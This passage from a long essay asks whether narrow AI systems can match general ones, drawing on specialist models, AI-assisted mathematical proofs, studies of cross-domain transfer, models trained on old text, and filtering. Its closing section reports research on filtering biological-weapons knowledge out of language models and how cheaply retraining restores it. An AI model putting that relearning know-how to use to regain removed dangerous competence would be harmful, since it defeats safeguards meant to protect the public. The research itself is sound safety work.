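They also had enormous amounts of training data with reliable answers. The archive of protein shapes holds the results of decades of laboratory work, and every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. AlphaGeometry had almost no human examples, but it could generate its own because the engine guarantees that each proof is valid.

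And none of them has to decide what to study. Someone else noticed that protein shapes matter, and chose BRCA1.

Developers have had little reason to build general models that compete in these fields. The models' training text contains few lists of atomic coordinates or grids of air pressure, and when a task requires a protein's shape, a general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, much as a human chemist does.

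### Programming and finance

Specialist systems have fared much worse where the work consists of text or code. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an unusually direct comparison. In 2024, OpenAI built o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. It took o1, a general model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and trained it further on programming problems. It also added a hand-designed procedure for the contest, in which the system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted up to 50 per problem.

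Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the same as the median contestant. OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, without o1-ioi's hand-designed procedure. It had learned by itself to write a slow, simple program and use its output to check a faster one.

On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1,673, o1-ioi 2,214 and o3 2,724. These ratings work like those in chess, where a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of

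1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

against the lower-rated one. For the 510 points between o3 and o1-ioi, this is 0.95. Specialising had added 541 points to o1, but going from o1 to the next general model added 1,051.

If specialising a model adds x points and general models gain g points a month, the specialised model's lead lasts x/g months. OpenAI announced o3's rating about three months after it announced o1-ioi. OpenAI could have regained a lead by specialising o3 too, but the extra effort achieves less once the general model is already better than nearly every human competitor.

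In finance, Shijie Wu and colleagues (2023) trained BloombergGPT from scratch on about 360 billion text fragments from financial documents and nearly as many from general sources. It beat other open models of its size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published scores with GPT-4's. On questions requiring several steps of arithmetic on a company's accounts, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was still better at identifying the names of people and companies, but a much older and simpler statistical method built for that task beat both.

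Neither comparison isolates the effect of breadth. GPT-4 took roughly ninety times as much computation to train as BloombergGPT, by Epoch AI's estimates, and o3 had more training in reasoning than o1. BloombergGPT wasn't really narrow, since half of its training text was general, and o1-ioi was a general model with additional training. Both cases are better evidence about which systems receive more investment than about whether training in other fields improves a model's performance in one.

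### From AlphaProof to general models

Ngo imagined a mind that understands mathematics deeply and nothing else. Mathematics is also the field where specialist systems looked strongest in 2024, when Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in the Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Thomas Hubert and colleagues (2025), its network trained on about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical text, and then on human-written Lean proofs. Google's general model Gemini translated about a million ordinary maths problems into some 80 million Lean statements for it to practise on. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the attempts that passed the check. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it also practised for days on variations of each problem.

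The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal notation. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

General models did better a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists gold-medal performance on Olympiad questions among the year's main advances. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points within the normal time limit. Both read the problems in English, so nobody had to translate them, and wrote their proofs in English. Specialisation still played a part, because Google had given its model extra training on proofs and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

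By 2026, general models were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. In May, an OpenAI model settled a well-known question about distances between points in the plane, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize.

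OpenAI then released hundreds of results in one day in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of them came from a single prompt. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those known methods give.

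Several of the results concern algorithms. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect a set of points, such as towns, given the cost of each possible link. Researchers had long wanted a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of possible links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November 2026 and wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. They checked, simplified and explained the method.

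On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the question with two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the determinant still takes fairly few operations to compute. The new proofs show that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent efficiently. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum circuit size of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) for a table with n rows, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's slightly weaker result has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

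### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude, a general model, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where a certain function equals zero. It implies tight limits on how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the version of Claude used as unreleased.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then went far beyond him. An older proof of a related result relies on functions with repeated zeros at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. As a substitute, Claude proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts. A sum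 over the numbers up to X would use √X of them, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge wrote that this suggestion would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

The published proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result. Two programs compared the final theorem with a definition of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

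Such checking lets a system try millions of ideas without anyone judging them, but the result can still be hard for people to understand. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written version as about 60,000 pages. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he did not understand the proof yet and would have to do the work (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

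General models can help with that work because they can use natural language. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI. She asked Astra what one component of the proof was meant to do, and it put together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. A system that produced only Lean could have found the proof, but it could not have answered her question.

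Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the AI could not have done it alone and that the proof doesn't mean general intelligence has arrived. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. The argument is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, but much less so for the October results that needed one prompt. In August, Anthropic had Claude translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took eleven days. A team of Claude agents wrote the proof and checked one another's statements. People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

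### Does skill at mathematics spread?

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, reacted to the Riemann proof by warning that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence behind such proofs may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like maths and coding, so AI models might solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

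Both could be right, because Yudkowsky is talking about a training method and Williams about what a model learns from it. If practice against an automatic checker works for proofs, it may also work for breaking into computers, since a program can test whether the break-in succeeded. The developer would still have to give a model trained only on proofs this second kind of practice. Whether that model would learn computer security faster than a fresh one is the same unanswered question about overlap.

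The Riemann proof required a lot of breadth, but within mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In a March interview quoted by Williams, Terence Tao had said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a solution would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A system that knew all of mathematics and nothing else would have had the same areas to connect.

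A system that accepted only Lean would have been harder to guide, though, because Alpöge would have had to turn each hunch into a precise statement, which is often most of the work. With Claude, he could describe a hunch about a simplified setting in ordinary language, and Claude could work out what he meant.

### Specialists on a general base

Developers still make specialised theorem provers, but they rarely train them from scratch. Three of the leading open provers in 2025 started from general language models: DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from DeepSeek-V3, Kimina-Prover from Qwen2.5, and Goedel-Prover-V2 from Qwen3. Qwen3, for instance, was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages.

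A prover built from a general model may answer ordinary questions badly after months of training on proofs, but modest fine-tuning would probably restore much of the lost competence. Anyone who wanted a persuasive system could also just download the original general model. A low persuasion score is therefore very weak evidence that such a prover's abilities are confined to mathematics. AlphaGeometry, by contrast, can't write a message because it never learned natural language.

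AlphaProof falls somewhere between a single-domain system and a general model. Its initial training covered only code and mathematical text, which is much less than a general model's training covers but enough to give it a head start in programming.

| System | Training | Kind of work | Competence outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein sequences and shapes | Fixed task | None in language or planning; easy to adapt to nearby biology |
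| Google DeepMind's hurricane model | Past weather and cyclone records | Fixed task | None outside weather |
| AlphaGeometry | Artificial geometry proofs | Fixed task | None, even in most of mathematics |
| Evo 2 | DNA from many kinds of organism | Fixed tasks | None outside biological sequences |
| AlphaProof | Code and mathematical text, then Lean | Fixed task | Probably a head start in programming |
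| BloombergGPT | Half financial text, half general | Fixed tasks | General language skills |
| o1-ioi | Broad, then programming | Fixed task | Probably most of o1's |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Broad, then Lean | Fixed task | Probably easy to recover |
| Claude, GPT-6.2 Astra | Broad | Fixed tasks and some open-ended research | High in many fields |

The last column is mostly inferred from each system's training data and the kinds of input it can take. Nobody has measured relearning effort for these systems across a wide range of fields.

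### From fixed tasks to research

The first four systems in the table show that the answer to the weak question is yes. Each does a valuable scientific task about as well as skilled professionals, or better, and its training doesn't obviously help it with persuasion or computer security. The strong question is about systems that do open-ended research, which none of the specialists in the table does.

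General models have done a little research. In August 2026, someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't settle the hypothesis, but it raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. It then offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising that a failed attempt has produced something worth publishing is closer to research than proving a given statement is.

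Most of the other mathematical results of 2026 began with a conjecture that people had chosen and stated long before. The models had to invent the method, but the goal was fixed and a checker could recognise success. Specialist systems have done well under similar conditions, so these results don't show that only a general system could have found the proofs.

It does support Bensinger's expectation that people would build general reasoners before they worked out how to build narrow ones for the same job. The companies had commercial reasons to build general reasoners, because the same model can prove theorems for mathematicians and write code for paying customers. No developer is known to have spent a comparable sum on a system that knows only mathematics, so the comparison between general and narrow systems is very uneven.

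One obstacle to building such a system was that people had written so little Lean code, so AlphaProof's developers needed a general model to translate their practice problems into Lean. That shortage is easing quickly. Williams estimates that the Riemann proof alone is probably longer than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

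## Can a system learn one science from that science's data alone?

As more machine-checked proofs become available, developers will find it easier to train a system only on formal mathematics. But even a large amount of data from a field may not be enough to learn it. If expert work depends on simpler skills that are hard to learn from the field's own data, even a specialist system will need training on data from outside the field.

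### A hard puzzle made of easy ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested this idea on small neural networks in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), using an artificial parity puzzle. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In a *sparse* parity puzzle, the answer is the parity of only a few positions in the string, and the network has to discover which positions from examples with answers.

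Their version, called compositional multitask sparse parity, packs several of these puzzles into one string. The string starts with control bits, which show which puzzles are on, and the rest are task bits. Each puzzle has its own set of task bits, with no overlap between sets. If several puzzles are on, the answer is the parity of all their task bits together.

For example, suppose there are two puzzles and twelve task bits. Positions 2, 5 and 9 count for puzzle A, positions 3, 7 and 12 count for puzzle B, and the other six never matter.

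| Control bits | Task bits | Puzzles switched on | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 011010011101 | A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 011010011101 | B | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 011010011101 | A and B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The network gets only the string and the answer. A network that can already do A and B can take a shortcut on the last row by computing the parity of the two separate answers (1 and 0), which is also the answer to the combination.

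The real experiment had four simple puzzles, each depending on four positions among 64 task bits, so the combination of all four depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple puzzles and the combination. Twenty-seven networks learned the combination within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the combination alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

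Those 40 networks did not fail for lack of relevant examples. All the networks got 2,000 examples of the combination in every batch, the set of examples a network processes before each update to its parameters. The successful ones also got 8,000 examples of the simple puzzles.

### Why the easy puzzles help

A solver that tries every possible set of positions would check about 4.9 × 10^14 sets to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 to choose 4. Four of the smaller searches would check about 2.5 million sets in total, so the large search would check nearly 200 million times as many.

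A nearly correct set is also useless. If the solver has found 15 of the 16 positions, the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so its answers are right only half the time. The solver gets no sign of progress on the combination until it has found every position, whereas the simple puzzles give signs along the way, like the clicks of the dials on Simon's safe.

Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments to their parameters rather than by going through sets of positions, but learning a parity this way also becomes drastically harder as the number of positions grows. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks, which had two hidden layers, worked out the four simple answers in one layer and combined them in the next. These networks only had to learn parities of 4 bits rather than a parity of 16.

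Networks with a single hidden layer fit this explanation fairly well. Only 19 of 40 learned the combination, and they took much longer. Widening the layer to match the two-layer version's parameter count didn't help (16 of 40 learned it). But these shallow networks still did better than the deep ones trained on the combination alone, so the simple puzzles must also help in some way that doesn't require a second layer.

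The networks need simple puzzles because of how they learn, not because of the problem itself. Each example gives one equation with 64 unknowns, which represent whether each of the 64 positions counts. An ordinary program for solving simultaneous equations could therefore learn the combination from about 70 examples, without seeing a simple puzzle. Current AI systems learn by small adjustments, so the result is relevant to them, but a better learning method might need less breadth.

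Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. The extra training in the experiment wasn't very broad either, since every simple puzzle was part of the combined puzzle. The equivalent for a chemistry system would be to add arithmetic, geometry and some physics. The experiment therefore supports teaching a specialist the parts of its own subject, but not teaching it everything.

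### Counting the prerequisites

It is hard to say how many parts a science has. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) presents a mathematical theory of language models that arranges skills in levels. In this theory, a model acquires an advanced skill only after it has all of that skill's prerequisites on the level below and has learned at least one concept connected with the skill.

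Suppose each skill above the first level has three prerequisites on the level below. A skill on the fifth level then depends on 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 others if no two skills share a prerequisite, but on only 12 if all skills on the same level have the same three prerequisites. A developer would want to know whether any of the skills chemistry depends on involve understanding people, but the skills in the theory are too abstract to show this.

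Training in skills that aren't prerequisites has a cost. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied parity puzzles that never combine, so that learning one doesn't help with another. In their simplified model of a network, the strength R of a skill after training time T is

R = S / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) e^(−2ηpST))

where S is the skill's full strength, R₀ is its small starting value, η sets the size of each adjustment, and p is the share of the training examples that concern this skill. Since p and T appear only as a product, a skill that gets a tenth of the examples takes ten times as long to learn. If fields were as independent as these puzzles, a specialist would learn its subject faster than a general model with the same resources.

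### From code to prose, and from maths to everything else

Researchers can change a language model's training data in one field and measure its performance in others. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues compared models trained on mixtures of code and text with models trained on text alone, and found that training on code improved their reasoning in ordinary language.

Adding code to a model's training data can also increase the total amount of data, which might help whatever the subject of the added data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) separates the two effects by adding code to a fixed amount of prose for some models and replacing prose with code for others. A higher share of code helped with maths and with tasks that require structured output, but it could hurt grammar and knowledge of the world. So code seems to teach something specific that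 is useful for some other tasks, rather than making a model better at everything.

More recent studies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those good at maths had improved little in other fields. They then trained two versions of the general model Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

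| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on maths apparently improved nearly everything, but part of this gain probably has little to do with maths. On the planning test, the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Another version, which had been trained to imitate short answers without long reasoning, reached 69.3 on it, although its maths average had risen only to 32.3. The original model may already have been able to do much of what the test required but failed to answer in the expected form. Without the planning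 test, reinforcement learning still raised the average for other reasoning from 36.6 to 46.2, while imitation raised it only to 37.5.

The version that imitated long solutions looks more like a specialist, since it gained 22 points in maths and lost 25 on tasks that require little reasoning. But Huan and colleagues measured only its performance at the time of the test, not how much training would restore what it had lost.

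Improvement also depends on what the model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six fields and two general models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models improved readily in maths, code and science, which are common in their earlier training data, even when the reinforcement learning was in another field. Keeping only problems of suitable difficulty improved performance in the training field but reduced the benefit to others. A developer might therefore get a narrower specialist by choosing practice problems according to difficulty.

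### New skills or new habits?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two general models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, October 2026). Both improved at maths, but on many tasks in other fields one model got better and the other got worse. If learning maths taught a model what those tasks require, both should have improved on them too.

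Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the attempts after training used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier attempts at that question. Those strategies could be new, or the original model might have used them given more attempts.

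Their theory explains how the same training can help one task and hurt another. In the simplest case, with one training problem, the model's preference for a strategy on a new problem changes according to

new weight = old probability × (probability on the training problem after training / before training)^c

where c measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal representation. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the new probabilities.

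Suppose the model can solve a problem by algebra or by checking every case. Training on a maths problem raises its use of algebra there from 20% to 80%. On a new problem it previously used each method half the time, and c is 0.5. The weight of algebra becomes 0.5 × √4 = 1, and that of checking cases becomes 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25. The model hasn't learned a new method, but it now uses algebra 80% of the time. Its chance of choosing the right method has risen from 50% to 80% if only algebra works on the new problem, but dropped to 20% if only checking cases works.

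All these reinforcement learning studies started from general models, which had already been trained on text about medicine, planning and programming. The studies show that a little training in one field can change how a model uses knowledge of another. To find out whether a system trained only on maths would learn programming more easily, researchers would need to restrict its training data from the start.

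### Models trained on old books

Some researchers restrict the training data from the start, but by date rather than by subject. They want models for studying history, or for testing whether a model can predict events that are missing from its training data.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers compared it with a "modern twin", which had the same design and training compute but was trained on web text. The old-text model was about as good as its twin at basic language tasks and at handling numbers. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

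Part of the remaining gap comes from errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text that standard software had read from scanned pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The comparison with the modern twin therefore reflects both missing subjects and misread words.

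All of these models are very weak by scientific standards. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, and compares it with other models on multiple-choice tests. ARC has an easy and a harder set of school science questions, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing gives about 25% on each.

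| Model | Latest training text | ARC, easy (%) | ARC, harder (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

TypewriterLM does barely better than guessing on the harder science questions. These questions are far easier than research, and an AI scientist on par with humans would get nearly all of them right.

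One reason is the amount of text. TypewriterLM's collection holds 54 billion text fragments, and Qwen3's is nearly 700 times as large. Other languages have even less old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, collects 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. A collection limited to one science would be smaller still. Royal Society papers make up only 70 million of TypewriterLM's fragments, although its library books also include science.

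These models aren't specialists either. The books they are trained on cover law, religion, fiction and politics, so a good model of this kind would be a generalist with old-fashioned knowledge, and it might well be persuasive.

The old-text models do show how much a system can do in a field that its training left out. Levine and colleagues gave their model some short programs in Python, a programming language created decades after 1930, and asked it to write new ones. Nearly all its attempts failed, and the correct ones were single lines or small changes to an example. Given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is far from professional programming, but the model needed only a few examples in its input and no further training.

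### Keeping a collection pure

A restricted collection often contains material that its builders meant to exclude. The 13-billion-parameter model from Levine and colleagues learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War because some later text got past their filter. Later text can get in when a modern book has the wrong date or an old one has a new introduction. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

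In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a classical Chinese model with no information from after 1840. The first collection, dated by a common rule of thumb, effectively ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century text. Liu replaced it with 12,262 redated and cleaned books, but a separate check still found later material. None of the tests on the finished model revealed this contamination.

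Limiting a collection of texts by subject would probably be harder than limiting it by date, because a text has one publication date but can cover several subjects. A chemistry paper can also contain statistics, computer code, a history of the field and arguments meant to persuade sceptical reviewers. Developers can avoid much of this problem by training on measurements instead of text, as AlphaFold's developers did, but then the system can't read a chemist's question.

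Later training can also bring in outside influences. Levine and colleagues trained their model to hold conversations partly by having Claude judge its answers. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in bulleted lists, a habit it had not learned from books of the 1920s. To avoid such influence, Luo and colleagues took all their model's example answers from old documents and allowed only words that appeared in the source passage, plus a short list of common ones such as "the".

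### A model that knows only beams

Restricting the data is easier if a program generates all of it. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, built Mini-Enedina, a language model that analyses how rotating shafts bend and wear out under load. It has 37.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers trained it from scratch on 60,000 artificial problems, each with a description in Portuguese, a program that solves it and the numerical results.

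On new problems from the same generator, the model's perplexity was about 1.08, where 1 is perfect. This means it gave the correct next text fragment a probability of about 93% on average. Much of each answer is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict, so the researchers expect a worse score on the numbers and physical reasoning. Every answer passed their automatic checks of structure and numbers, but on the hardest problems the model failed to stop correctly 15% of the time.

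Mini-Enedina produced repetitive, incoherent text when asked about history, literature or general physics, so its abilities are about as narrow as a language model's can be. Nobody has measured how much effort it would take to teach it another subject, but its training gives it very little to build on.

Mini-Enedina's expertise is also very limited. It can't analyse a flat plate, let alone decide whether a machine needs a shaft. It learned from answers produced by conventional software, which its developers already had and which doesn't make prediction errors. No engineer assessed its work, and the researchers did not compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same problems. They predict, but have not shown, that a billion-parameter model trained only on structural mechanics would beat a general model a hundred times larger on structural problems.

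Even this specialist had to start with easier problems. At first, 70% of its training problems were about how shafts bend, 20% were about stress and 10% were about fatigue, the gradual damage that repeated loading causes. The share of harder problems then rose. The easier problems were also about shafts, so the model could learn the prerequisites without leaving the domain.

### Prerequisites or quantity?

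Broad data might help a model because it teaches skills that the specialty depends on, or because there is much more of it than there is specialist data. These explanations have very different consequences for someone who wants to build a specialist.

If a system can't learn a science without its prerequisites, a chemistry system has to learn every skill that chemistry requires, however much chemistry data its developers have. The developers can leave other fields out of its training. The system's safety then depends on which skills are prerequisites, which might include programming but not negotiation.

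If only the quantity of data matters, the extra data needn't come from any particular field. Developers could use harmless filler or generate more data within the specialty. The minimum breadth might then be close to zero in any science where a simulator or proof checker can supply unlimited examples.

The parity experiment supports the explanation that missing prerequisites are the problem, because 2 billion examples of the combination did not make up for the missing simple puzzles. AlphaGeometry's successor better fits the explanation that the problem is too little data, since enough artificial proofs made up for the lack of broader mathematical training. The old-text models could be weak for either reason, because their training collections are small and lack a century of science.

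To separate the explanations, researchers could train several models on 500 billion fragments of text each. Every model would get the same 50 billion fragments of chemistry text, but the remaining 450 billion would differ between models. The researchers would then test each model on chemistry problems that were new to all of them.

| Training data | Expected chemistry skill if prerequisites matter | Expected chemistry skill if quantity matters |
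|---|---|---|
| The same chemistry text, ten times over | Poor | Poor |
| Chemistry, plus 450 billion fragments of maths, physics and laboratory methods | Good | Good |
| Chemistry, plus 450 billion fragments of chess games | Poor | Good |
| 500 billion fragments of different chemistry text | Poor, unless the text also teaches the prerequisites | Good |

If the chess model did badly and the maths and physics model did well, the researchers could then look for the minimum breadth of training data needed. They would leave out one supporting subject at a time, replace it with more of the others, and see whether the model got worse at chemistry. They should also include subjects that nobody expects to matter, such as biographies and court reports, in case some understanding of people helps.

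The models would have to be large. A small one might never get beyond textbook chemistry, which probably has fewer prerequisites than research does.

### Many circuits or one algorithm?

Michaud and colleagues end their paper by asking what a general model has learned. It may have learned a huge collection of circuits, which are parts of the network that each do a particular job. If so, a competent specialist would need only the circuits for its own tasks. The model's intelligence may instead come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything, and then it could be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

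This is close to Hanson's old disagreement with Yudkowsky, except that researchers can now look for the circuits. The parity networks can't settle the disagreement, because their designers built the puzzle out of separate parts. The strategies Cheng and colleagues found in Qwen are between specialized and general. For example, binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, which is useful in many programs but doesn't help with comforting a patient. A general model could easily contain many circuits that serve one field, some that serve several and a few that serve nearly all.

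The chemistry experiment could provide some evidence if it included one more model, whose 450 billion extra fragments came from a wide mixture of law, novels, history and sport. If models use separate circuits for different subjects, this mixture should help with chemistry much less than physics does. If they use a unified algorithm, the mixture might help nearly as much as physics, because any sufficiently varied training would lead the model to the same algorithm, though chess alone might not. In that case, a model that learned chemistry from maths and physics would probably have found the algorithm too, and teaching it persuasion would take far less effort than training a new system.

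## Can other competence be kept out of a general model, or removed from it?

Most developers who want a chemistry system would rather narrow a general model than train a new one from scratch, because they already have general models with a lot of chemistry knowledge. They can do this through data filtering, which removes material on a subject from the training data before training starts, or unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge or skills from a trained model.

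Most research on keeping competence out of a general model, or removing it, has tried to exclude one dangerous subject and leave everything else intact. Capability specialisation is a larger goal, because the model has to lose nearly everything except one subject. These experiments are still a good place to start, since a developer who can't get hacking out of a general model is unlikely to be able to limit that model to chemistry.

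Several of them measure the relearning cost, which is the data and computation needed to bring a missing or removed competence up to a given level. Unlike the relearning effort defined earlier, it excludes expert labour.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build language models that know nothing useful about biological weapons. They started with a list of technical terms that a general model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of the terms. The other documents, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set.

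Many flagged documents are harmless, since a school textbook can also mention pathogens. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, and used it to check the flagged documents. In the data for the last stage of training, it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Because the word search takes little computation and the model ran only on the documents it flagged, the whole filter used less than 1% of the computation used for training.

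The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one on all the data, one on only the unflagged documents, and one on the unflagged documents plus those that the small model had cleared in the last stage. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

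O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model got about half right, but always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model has to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version.

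The filter had no visible effect on test scores for common sense, reading comprehension or 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area. But the models were weak by current standards and the tests used short questions, so they could have missed a loss that shows up only in long or difficult work.

O'Brien and colleagues also retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (short fragments of text) about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted the retraining for 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training. But the retraining data was only about one part in 1,800 of the size of the original training data, which the researchers agree is not much. Anyone with the money for a hundred steps of retraining could probably also pay for several thousand more.

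They expect the data to be a bigger obstacle than the computation. Creating the public questions and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. The size of this obstacle depends heavily on the subject, since someone teaching a chemistry model persuasion can find suitable examples in any library.

The filter also left the models able to use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could hardly answer without reading a short passage, but could answer easily after reading it. The filtered models did well when the passage was in the prompt, so they lacked information rather than skill.

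Teaching the models false information didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI write false versions of the 24,000 documents that had supplied the technical terms, and added them to the training data. The models became slightly slower to learn the real facts, but their scores on the weapons questions often rose. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing what a right answer looks like.

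### Filtering single words

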